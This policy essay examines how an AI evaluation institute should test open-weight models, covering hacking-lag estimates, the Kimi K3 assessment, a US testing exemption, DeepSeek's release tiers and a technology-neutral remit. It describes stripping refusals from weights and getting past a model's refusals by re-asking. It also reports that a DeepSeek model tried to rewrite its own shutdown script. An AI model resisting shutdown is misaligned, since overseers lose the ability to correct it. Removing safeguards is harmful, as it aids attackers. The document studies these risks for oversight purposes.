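I think an institute should start by tracking the tools, because that takes fewer resources, and test agents only with tools that are both dangerous when experts use them and easy for agents to run. It is well placed to do both. The Frontier Model Forum says AI developers are not in a position to monitor the wider range of biological tools, so someone else has to. Refusals prevented outside researchers from measuring some of the strongest agents, but developers often give government testers versions with fewer safeguards.

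## Open-weight models

Government testers who want a closed model without its safeguards have to ask the developer for it. They can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model themselves, but so can anyone else. Open-weight models are therefore the easiest for an institute to study and the hardest to do anything about after release.

### What publication changes

Developers release models in three main ways, which differ in what outsiders can get:

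| | Weights | Training data and code | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight | Private | Private | GPT-6 Astra |
| Open-weight | Anyone can download them | Often partly or wholly private | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Open-source, in the strict sense | Anyone can download them | Public | Evo 2 |

An attacker needs only the weights, so an institute can treat open-weight and open-source models alike when deciding what to test. Public training data mainly helps testers, who can search it for dangerous material such as viral genomes.

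A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The official version was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate. Closed models can also be difficult to recall. An OpenAI executive told British MPs that the company does not always control its models when someone else hosts them (TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*). But the hosting company can still switch off its service, which nobody can do for thousands of private copies.

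The developer also can't see what people do with a downloaded copy, so it can't spot an attack or ban the attacker. The copy keeps the refusals trained into its weights, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people with the weights can often remove these refusals easily. Hugging Face hosts many "abliterated" copies, which have had their refusals removed. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, explained in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that abliteration makes a model willing to answer but no more capable.

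Some open-weight models are too large to run on a home computer. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 800 gigabytes of memory. Most people who want to use such a model have to rent servers or pay a hosting company, which could notice misuse if it looked. Smaller open-weight models run on a laptop, where nobody else can see what they are doing.

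Open-weight models have real benefits. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. A business can adapt one to its work, and the developer cannot later change or withdraw the business's copy. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some of AISI's safety research requires. The developer's rivals also benefit. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

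### AISI's estimate of the lag

In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had picked as likely leaders among open-weight models when they came out.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the best models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, from five months earlier.

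AISI also used The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new.

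AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on the long attack, which was more than seven months.

The narrowing is plausible but not certain, because the new estimate covers only two models, the two ranges overlap, and AISI has not published the 2025 results in detail. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, which matters most, so the finding that GLM-5.2 keeps up at every level has the least support there. However, AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per task, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

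AISI did little to tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated networks were easier to attack than well-defended real ones because they had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. If planning is the problem, better agent software might help the same model get much further without changes to its weights.

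DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards barely hindered AISI. The model refused a few tasks, mostly ones that involved reverse engineering software, and AISI got past these refusals by asking again.

The open-weight models were also cheaper at the developers' advertised prices:

| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| One full attempt at The Last Ones | GLM-5.2: $46 | Opus 4.6: $85 |
| One full attempt at The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 | Opus 4.5: $85 |
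| One short task that both models always solved | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | Opus 4.6: $15.17 |
| One short task that both models always solved | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 | Opus 4.5: $12.50 |

An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help only if some failures are due to chance, since a model that can never get past a certain step will fail every time. An attacker who runs the weights on their own hardware will have different costs.

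### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together between those dates, and CAISI posted the results on 23 July (CAISI, 2026).

The testers used ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from reproducing a crash to making the target run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never reached that last stage, while the strongest closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. This is a wide gap, but it doesn't prove that Kimi K3 can never reach the last stage, because a model with a true success rate of 7% would still have about a one in 20 chance of failing on all 41.

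Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had scored 21% in CAISI's earlier assessment, so scores can differ by a few points from one test to another. But Kimi K3 also outperformed GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average compared with step 11. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average.

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3's one success shows that it can complete all the steps, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. In a real network, some of the failed attempts would set off alarms. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone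 directs it to and gives it initial access.

Kimi K3 attempted every kind of attack the testers asked for. The American models did too, but only because the testers had switched off their outer safeguards. The tests therefore compared the help anyone can get from Kimi K3 with the help only a few approved users can get from the American models. An ordinary criminal might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

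### Why the lag estimates differ

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. AISI put the same model five months behind on its short tasks and described the gap as narrowing. The main estimates are:

| Open-weight model | Who measured | What they tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Epoch AI | 41 benchmarks | About 9 months |
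| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Long simulated attack | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several domains | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Just over 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes agree when they measure the same thing. Both found that GLM-5.2 hacks about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI's eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro is for general ability, including the abstract puzzles and code-translation tasks on which that model did especially badly. Task length matters too, since both open-weight models lagged further behind on the long attack than on short tasks.

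CAISI's use of a straight trend line can also make a lag look longer than it is. Just before a sudden jump in ability, the line runs above the real models, so it reaches a given score earlier than they did. This made little difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because the closest real model, GPT-5, was also about eight months older.

Whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is growing or shrinking depends on whether we measure it in months or in ability. Suppose that in September 2025 the best closed model scored 100 and the best open-weight model scored 80, a level that closed models had reached eight months earlier. By June 2026 the scores are 180 and 130, and closed models had reached 130 only four months earlier. The lag has halved, but the gap in ability has grown from 20 points to 50.

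These numbers are invented, but something similar happened in the spring of 2026. AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched a model from before the jump. Open-weight models were therefore catching up when the gap was measured in months, but falling behind when it was measured in scores. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon an open-weight model will make the same jump.

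### The American exemption

On 4 August 2026, White House officials met staff from leading American AI companies to discuss the voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that they told the companies the framework would not cover open-weight models. Three unnamed people confirmed this to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The government has not published its reasons, but a reasonable case for the exemption would have four premises:

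1. Open-weight models trail the closed frontier, so the government will already have seen whatever they can do.
2. Foreign companies build most of the best ones and would not submit them.
3. Anyone can test an open-weight model after release, so the government does not need early access.
4. Reviews would burden American open-weight developers and leave the market to China.

Open-weight models can be dangerous even if they trail the frontier, as they did in hacking in July. The government set up the framework because of what Mythos Preview could do in April, and an open-weight model with the same abilities would still be dangerous if it arrived seven months later. It would arguably be more dangerous, because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and nobody could restrict access to the open-weight model. To judge how much harm a new open-weight model could add, officials should compare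 it with what attackers already have, which is mostly older open-weight models. Kimi K3, for example, was clearly better than GLM-5.2.

The exemption covers American open-weight models, including OpenAI's, as well as foreign ones. Foreign developers are unlikely to give the NSA their unreleased models. Moonshot, for example, has little reason to do so. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of illegally acquiring Nvidia chips and of improperly training on the output of American models. But the framework is voluntary, so inviting foreign developers would have almost no downside even if most of them refused.

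Some Chinese companies accept outside testing. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models. A company that hires its own evaluator may still refuse to work with a rival government.

Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, which helps defenders know what to prepare for. But testing then is too late to affect the decision to publish the weights. For a closed model, the developer could still respond to a late warning by adding a filter or suspending access.

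**Reviews would hurt American developers.** Hedlin (2026) makes the best version of this argument in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Chinese open-weight models would continue to spread if American companies stopped releasing their own. Some American developers already struggle to raise money because they give their main product away. Hedlin also thinks the United States is well placed to invent safeguards that are hard to remove, which other countries could then copy.

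This argument is strong against a ban, fairly strong against a long compulsory delay, and much weaker against a voluntary review of up to 30 days. Hedlin also wants the government to reward American developers whose open-weight models meet set performance and safety standards, which would require someone to test the models.

The premises therefore support exempting open-weight models from compulsory licensing, but give little reason to exclude them from a voluntary scheme. An early review could be especially useful for a model that nobody can withdraw after release, because banks and hospitals could use the model during the 30 days to look for security flaws before attackers had access to it.

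The exemption closes one route to early access, but an institute can still test a model by using the hosted version or downloading the weights. CAISI updated its Kimi K3 results on 12 August, eight days after the White House meeting, and it had tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, long before the framework existed. *DeepSeek has seen global surge despite model risks, US CAISI analysis says* (Whitford, 2025) reported CAISI's finding that worldwide downloads had surged despite security weaknesses and answers that echoed Chinese Communist Party messaging.

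### Who benefits from the warnings?

Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, told a security conference that the administration wants to support American open-source AI. He wants a flexible framework and argued that formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished it. This is a fair criticism of detailed rules, but it applies less to an institute, which can change its tests whenever models change.

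Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia as of August 2026, has argued that open-weight models are good for AI's long-term development and help make it more secure. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

Critics suspect companies like Anthropic of self-interest because cheaper Chinese models compete with theirs. By AISI's prices, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved short tasks for about a forty-fifth of what Opus 4.5 cost. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety concerns are genuine but warned against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found it suspicious that American companies called for a slowdown just as Chinese models were undercutting them.

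The suspicion is reasonable and a good reason not to let developers decide which of their rivals' models get tested, but it does not show that the warnings are false. The evidence that safeguards are easy to remove and that the lag is only months comes largely from AISI, which does not sell a model. Huang had a commercial interest too, because companies that run their own models need chips. DeepSeek built its reputation on open weights but has now set conditions for withholding them, which also gives the warnings some support.

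### How others treat open weights

The cautious American approach dates from 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, studied open weights for the Biden administration. It advised against restricting them for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. The advice was sensible, but it depended on someone doing the monitoring. It also came two years before Kimi K3, so it doesn't show how large the risk is now.

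The European Union's AI Act also makes an exception for open models. Article 53(2) exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The most capable open models therefore lose the exemption in the EU, whereas the American exemption reportedly applies to all open models.

The EU's approach is better for catching dangerous models, although it relies on the compute threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, so it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP if its developers trained it on about 34 trillion tokens:

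10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 49 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹³

That amount is a little over twice what DeepSeek used for V3. If DeepSeek used slightly less than that amount for a model, there would be no legal presumption about its capabilities, and the exemption would apply unless the Commission designated it.

In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of stronger protection when a release is irreversible. The MPs on the committee want a new regulator that could delay or ban deployment and require independent checks of developers' safety claims, according to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers. AISI would supply technical evidence but stay separate from the regulator.

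Suspending a service does not stop people from using weights they have already downloaded, so the committee is right to want safeguards during development. But a British regulator could not stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model. The committee accepts that domestic law is not enough, and wants ministers to seek cooperation on high-risk releases during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027.

### DeepSeek's conditions

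*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers of release that depend on safety, instead of a simple choice between open and closed. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) had already moved in this direction by making risk a factor in the company's release decisions. DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks.

*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) explains that DeepSeek's policy treats launching a hosted model and publishing its weights as separate decisions. DeepSeek will assign each model one of three tiers in each of four domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

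| Tier | Ability in that domain | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis of how close the model is to a "red line", protective measures, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and an analysis showing a safety margin below the red line |

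At L2, DeepSeek must favour measures that still work after release and consider publishing in stages. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that every model DeepSeek plans to publish must also be tested in all four domains without its outer filters.

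In Concordia AI's evaluation, the DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without those filters and 12% of the time with them. Testing only the hosted version would have understated the downloadable model's rate by a factor of more than three.

Separate tiers for each domain are a clear improvement on a single overall score. For example, Kimi K3 would have been L2 for hacking at release, because it beat GLM-5.2 but not the best American models. The L1 rule also makes some sense, because a model weaker than one already available adds little danger. But one reckless release by a competitor would raise the L1 threshold, and DeepSeek could then publish weaker but still dangerous models with only its usual evaluation. A model can also drop from L3 to L2 just because closed models have improved. L2 models need a red-line analysis, which partly corrects for this,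 but L1 models do not.

Outsiders will also struggle to check the results. The red lines rely mostly on expert judgement, DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margins, and the ethics committee consists mainly of DeepSeek employees. Of 857 models from China's nine leading AI companies, only 3.6% had published safety test results by October 2026, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Actualno adds that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with weaker hacking abilities. Unlike a filter, this kind of safeguard stays with the weights when they are copied, though further training might undo it.

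Under the policy, DeepSeek may in future offer its strongest models only as a hosted service. An institute that monitored only DeepSeek's downloadable models would then miss the strongest ones.

### When to test

An institute can use its tests of closed models to forecast what open-weight models will be able to do. If a closed model crosses a danger level, the institute can estimate when open-weight models will cross it by adding the likely lag to the closed model's release date. The table gives these estimates for three models that were especially good at hacking.

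| Closed models | Released | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 | February 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 | July 2027 |

Kimi K3 fits this forecast, since it came out only three months after the April models and fell well short of the frontier. The dates are rough because they assume that open-weight developers can match a sudden jump as quickly as they matched slower progress. An institute should still plan for the earliest date, since preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. Most of the forecast window for matching Mythos Preview had passed by December 2026, so an institute should already be comparing each new open-weight model with Mythos Preview.

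Early access to closed models gives defenders more warning. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, an institute that tests a closed model 30 days before release can warn defenders about five months before an open-weight model matches it. If the institute waits until release and then takes six weeks to publish, defenders get only about two and a half months.

The institute should then test the open-weight model itself, ideally before the weights are released. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after its hosted launch, and AISI and CAISI took only seven days to publish preliminary results. DeepSeek's separate approvals could make such gaps more common. A quick screen requires only a hosted model and is inexpensive. At AISI's prices, ten attempts at The Last Ones would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

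Testers can evaluate the model more fully once they have the weights. They can remove its refusals, give it more tokens and train it a little further, as a capable attacker would. They should also repeat the long attacks when better agent software appears, in case poor planning limited the earlier results.

### Which modified copies to follow

People can make any number of modified copies of an open-weight model, so no institute could test them all, but most don't need testing. Copies compressed to use less memory are usually no more capable than the original, and neither are abliterated copies, which are modified not to refuse requests. An institute that has already tested the original without refusals knows roughly what an abliterated copy can do.

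Three kinds of copy deserve more attention:

- **Copies with new training in a dangerous field.** Training on virology papers or hacking records can add abilities that the original lacked. It can also restore abilities that the developer removed, as Maiwald and colleagues found with protein models.
- **Small copies that keep most of the ability.** If someone distils a model that needs a rack of servers into one that runs on a laptop, many more people can use it, and no hosting company can watch them.
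- **Copies packaged with tools.** An agent that comes ready to run a protein-design model or a set of hacking programs may let a novice do what previously took an expert.

Monitoring these copies can be simple. An analyst could check model-sharing sites each week for descendants of the strongest open-weight models, read what their makers say about the training data, and screen the most downloaded ones. A copy with few downloads may also be worth screening if its training data are alarming, since one competent attacker is enough to cause harm.

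The modified copies that matter most may never be published, because a criminal group or a hostile state has no reason to share its version. An institute can estimate what those copies could do by fine-tuning the original model on a modest budget, say a few thousand dollars, and measuring how much its dangerous abilities improve. If they improve a lot, the institute should base its warning on the modified version, even if nobody has published one like it.

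## Writing a technology-neutral remit

A technology-neutral remit does not depend on a model's architecture, training method, size or form of release. If an institute instead added a clause for each kind of model, such as protein models, agents and modified copies, its remit would soon be long and would still leave out whatever developers invent next. Lawyers have argued about technology-neutral rules for about 20 years, mostly in connection with telephones and the internet.

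### Three meanings of neutrality

People who call for neutrality mean different things by it, as Reed noted in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007). Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, distinguish three meanings:

- The law treats technologies that do the same job in the same way.
- The law does not favour one technology over another. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) emphasise this meaning in EU telecoms law, where it leaves the market to decide which technologies succeed.
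- The law's wording still works after the technology has changed.

American surveillance law once treated the same call differently depending on the technology that carried it. The National Security Agency faced far more obstacles in listening to a foreigner's call if it went through a fibre-optic cable than if it went by satellite. Congress removed that difference in 2007 and 2008.

For an evaluation institute, equal treatment means giving the same attention to two models that would help an attacker equally, even if one writes English and the other writes protein sequences. Favouring one technology commercially is a smaller worry, because testing a model rarely affects its sales. It matters a great deal that the wording still applies as technology changes, because ministers seldom rewrite a remit.

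These aims can conflict. The original draft of the EU's AI Act regulated uses of AI in areas such as education and policing, with no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules after ChatGPT appeared. France, Germany and Italy objected that a two-tier system would not be technology-neutral. They were right that the system singled out one kind of AI, but without it the Act would have been out of date before taking effect.

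Neutrality also doesn't require identical rules for everything, as ITIF's *The AI Act Should Be Technology-Neutral* (2023) points out. An institute can test a chatbot with human volunteers and a protein model against published experiments, and still be neutral if both tests measure the same kind of harm. ITIF mainly objected that the Act covered far more than the machine-learning systems whose workings nobody can interpret. That is an objection to the law's breadth, and limiting the law to those systems would tie it more closely to one technology.

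A rule can depend on a technology without naming it. Birnhack argues in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* that such rules often assume a particular technology, and that people notice the assumption only when a new technology comes along. For example, EU telecoms law in 2002 defined a communications service as one that mainly carries signals over a network. Lawmakers had ordinary telephone calls in mind when they wrote this neutral-sounding definition. Meyers and colleagues recount that some duties then applied to telephone companies but not to internet services that often did the same job.

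Definitions of "frontier AI" can also assume a particular kind of model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model, typically a large language model, and excludes open-source models and models with niche uses. That scope is reasonable for a study of how outside testers can safely access closed models, but an institute that copied it into its remit would exclude both Kimi K3 and ESM3.

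### Ohm's case against neutral rules

The law professor Paul Ohm thinks legislators should stop treating technology neutrality as a principle. *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (Ohm, 2010) makes three main objections.

Technology-neutral rules can treat technologies alike despite differences that matter. Some lawyers argue that border guards should be able to search a laptop as freely as a pad of paper, because the law should be neutral. Civil liberties groups reply that a laptop holds far more private information. Ohm thinks the comparison between laptops and paper should settle the question, and that calling neutrality a principle adds nothing to that comparison.

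Neutral rules also tend to overreach. In 1994 Congress required telecommunications companies to make their systems easy to wiretap. The hearings had focused on digital telephone networks, but the law used general terms. In 2005 regulators extended it to broadband internet and some internet calls, which Congress had barely discussed.

Finally, vague wording moves power from the legislature to the executive. Officials decide what the law covers, often in secret, and don't have to return to Congress when the technology changes.

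Ohm sees an advantage in laws that go out of date. An American law on monitoring whom people call once covered only "numbers dialed". It applied to mobile phones without amendment but did not fit the internet, so officials had to ask Congress for new powers. Ohm calls this a technology sunset. It came at about the right time, whereas a fixed expiry date could easily have come too early or too late. If the law had expired every four years, Congress would have had almost nothing to discuss at the first renewal in 1990.

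An overly broad remit does less harm in an evaluation institute than in surveillance, because it wastes some weeks of staff time on harmless models but doesn't intrude on anyone's private calls. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, warn that neutral rules may tempt regulators to extend their authority too early. They think regulators of fast-moving markets should lean towards doing nothing, because a mistaken restriction does more harm than a missed one. An evaluation institute should lean towards including a model, because it restricts nobody and might otherwise miss a weapon.

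Ohm's worry about executive power is more serious here, because a vague remit would let officials choose models for reasons that outsiders cannot check. Critics already make this complaint about the unpublished American framework.

The argument for letting rules expire works poorly for an evaluation institute. Ohm accepts that narrow laws are safe only because broader rules remain in the background. When a surveillance law lapses, for example, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution still limits searches, and telephone companies that fear lawsuits still hesitate to help. If an institute's remit does not cover a new kind of model, there may be no other rule under which anyone would test it, so the remit itself has to be the broad background rule.

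### A neutral mandate with a specific list

Vague wording stays applicable longer, but people need precise wording to know what the rules require. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, suggests handling this trade-off by combining abstract and concrete rules at several levels and reviewing them periodically. Meyers and colleagues similarly recommend a general law, with an expert authority filling in details that it can revise quickly.

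Ministers could give an institute a short mandate that names the harms it should look for, and the institute could keep its own technical list that translates the mandate into benchmarks, compute figures and types of data. AISI began with something similar in 2023, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it a one-sentence mission and a separate set of evaluation priorities, which the department expected to expand.

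The technical list should bring models into scope but never exclude them. Suppose the list includes every language model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A smaller model that helps people make weapons would still be in scope, because the mandate covers it. Without this rule, staff under pressure would soon treat the list as the whole remit.

Ohm recommends describing a technology in terms one or two steps more general than its product name. When Congress once required reports on a surveillance tool, it identified the tool by its model number, DCS-1000. That was too narrow, but "software" would have been far too broad, so Ohm suggests a term such as "packet-capture device". An institute's list could likewise refer to "models that predict viral traits", which is broader than one product and much narrower than "biological AI".

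Publishing the list, with reasons for each change, would partly answer the objection about executive power. The kinds of model on the list would not have to stay secret, though some test questions and danger thresholds would.

Maxwell and Bourreau argue that rules based on results cost more to check than rules based on design, and may be unsuitable where checking is difficult and a failure could be disastrous, as in a nuclear power station. Both conditions apply to dangerous AI, so an institute also needs cruder criteria that it can check quickly, even if they are less neutral.

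### Comparing the criteria

The table shows scores for five possible criteria, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The scores are judgements based on the hard cases in earlier sections, and they apply to an institute that cannot compel developers to give it information.

| Criterion | Neutrality | Ease of checking | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Training compute | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tested capability | 3 | 1 | 3 |
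| Training data in a dangerous field | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Form of release | 1 | 3 | 1 |

**Generality** does not depend on a model's architecture, and it is usually easy to judge, except in cases such as ESM3. But a remit based on it would treat a narrow model differently from an equally dangerous broad one, and would leave out most biological models.

**Training compute** depends on model size and on how developers currently build models, and outsiders often have to estimate it. Meyers and colleagues expect it to become a worse guide to risk as small models improve. Amazon and Microsoft supported their project, but evidence from distilled and specialised models also suggests this.

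**Tested capability** scores highest on neutrality because a test of harm can apply to any design. It also covers the most, provided the institute has a test for every area of harm. It scores lowest on ease of checking because someone has to build and run those tests.

**Training data** can reveal a small biological model that the compute criterion would miss. It would not have revealed the drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules, and it is less useful for chatbots, whose developers often keep their data private.

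**Form of release** takes a minute to check, but a remit limited to closed models would miss Kimi K3, and one limited to open-weight models would miss the models that are best at hacking.

It makes more sense to define the remit by capability than to add up the scores, which would be misleading because a criterion that is easy to check is of little use if it misses the dangerous models. The other criteria can then serve as evidence of capability. Meyers and colleagues similarly accept technology-specific measures when they are reasonable proxies for risk.

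### A candidate rule

The following rule is an illustration, which no institute has adopted:

> A model is in scope if evidence suggests that, alone or with common tools, it comes near the best performance in a named area of harm, or gives people material uplift over what is already available to them. This applies regardless of the model's architecture, size, breadth or form of release.

"Evidence suggests" is a deliberately low standard, so that the institute does not have to test a model to find out whether the remit covers it. A developer's paper, a predecessor's score or a dataset of human viruses would be enough.

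The mandate would name the areas of harm, which might include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. The technical list would define "near" and "material" for each area. For cyberattacks, "near" might mean no more than six months behind the best model. For biological weapons, "material" might mean that people with the model complete a harmless practice task twice as often as people with the best tools they already had.

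The rule needs both conditions. If it covered only models close to the most capable one, it could exclude an open-weight model because a far stronger model existed that hardly anyone could use. If it covered only models that give uplift, the institute might ignore a leading model that is not yet dangerous but whose successor will be.

"Available to them" means available in practice, with safeguards working. Mythos Preview went only to selected organisations, so it would not count as already available to criminals.

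The phrase "with common tools" could bring almost every piece of scientific software into the remit, since an agent can combine any of them. To prevent this, the institute should ask whether the combination would be just as dangerous with another public tool in the model's place. If so, the model adds no extra danger and can stay off the list.

The rule decides only whether a model is in scope. How much work it gets depends on its tier:

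| Tier | What the institute does | What moves a model up |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Records the model's release, training data, known abilities and the tools it works with | A predecessor came close to a danger level, the training data include dangerous material, a new agent can run the model, or its developer plans to publish the weights |
| Screen | Runs a cheap test, or has an expert read the published results | The score passes a cut-off, or the screen cannot measure the ability that caused concern |
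| Full evaluation | Tests the model in depth with safeguards off | Already the highest tier |

A model should be able to skip a tier. If its predecessor was already dangerous, screening it would waste a week.

The institute could take a model off the list for any of these reasons:

- It is no longer near the best and adds nothing to what people can freely get.
- A full evaluation found no dangerous ability, and nobody has since given the model new training or better tools.
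- The developer has withdrawn it and no copies remain.

New safeguards would not be a reason to stop monitoring a model, because an attacker may get past them. The institute should also keep its notes on a model it stops monitoring, in case a new agent makes that model easier to use.

Every entry on the technical list would have a review date at most six months away. The institute would revise the list every three months, and ministers would review the mandate every two years. Because fixed dates can come too late, some events should also force a review. For example, if a leading model used less compute than a figure on the list, that figure would lapse until the staff reconsidered it. This would provide the benefit of Ohm's technology sunset while keeping the mandate in force.

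### Eight cases

| Case | In scope? | Why | Starting tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading closed model | Yes | It solved AISI's hardest cyberattack test | Full evaluation |
| Its unreleased successor | Yes | Its predecessor was already in scope | Monitor until the developer gives access, then full evaluation |
| Kimi K3, when it came out | Yes | It was better at hacking than the open-weight models people already had | Full evaluation |
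| A copy of Kimi K3 tuned on virology papers | Yes | The new training may have added dangerous abilities | Screen, for biology only |
| ESM3, smallest version | Unclear | It depends on whether ESM3 beats other public models on viral proteins | Screen |
| The toxic-molecule model of 2022 | Yes, once its results were public | It proposed chemical warfare agents within hours | Screen |
| AlphaFold, a structure predictor | Probably not | Other public models can do the same job | None, but note it as a common tool |
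| An agent that runs biological tools | Yes, if it can run a dangerous one for a novice | The pair may do what neither could do alone | Screen with a harmless tool, then full evaluation of the pair |

The American cyber designation would clearly cover only GPT-6.2 Astra and its successor, and only if OpenAI volunteered them. The candidate rule covers more because it includes other kinds of harm and does not exempt downloadable models, but it would also create much more work.

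The tiers limit that work. The tuned copy, for example, needs only a biology screen, because the institute has already tested Kimi K3's hacking.

### Where the rule works badly

The rule fails when the institute has no evidence about a model. Before 2022, an institute would have had no reason to include the toxic-molecule model unless its technical list covered drug design as a whole. It would also miss a model that a company or hostile state kept completely secret. Better wording cannot solve this, so the institute needs regular conversations with developers and help from intelligence services.

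Open-weight models can improve gradually without any single release giving attackers material uplift over what people already had. If each new model gives an attacker 5% more help than the last one, the help grows by 63% after ten releases (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though all ten models may be far behind the best closed model. The institute should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model at the time of the institute's last warning to ministers.

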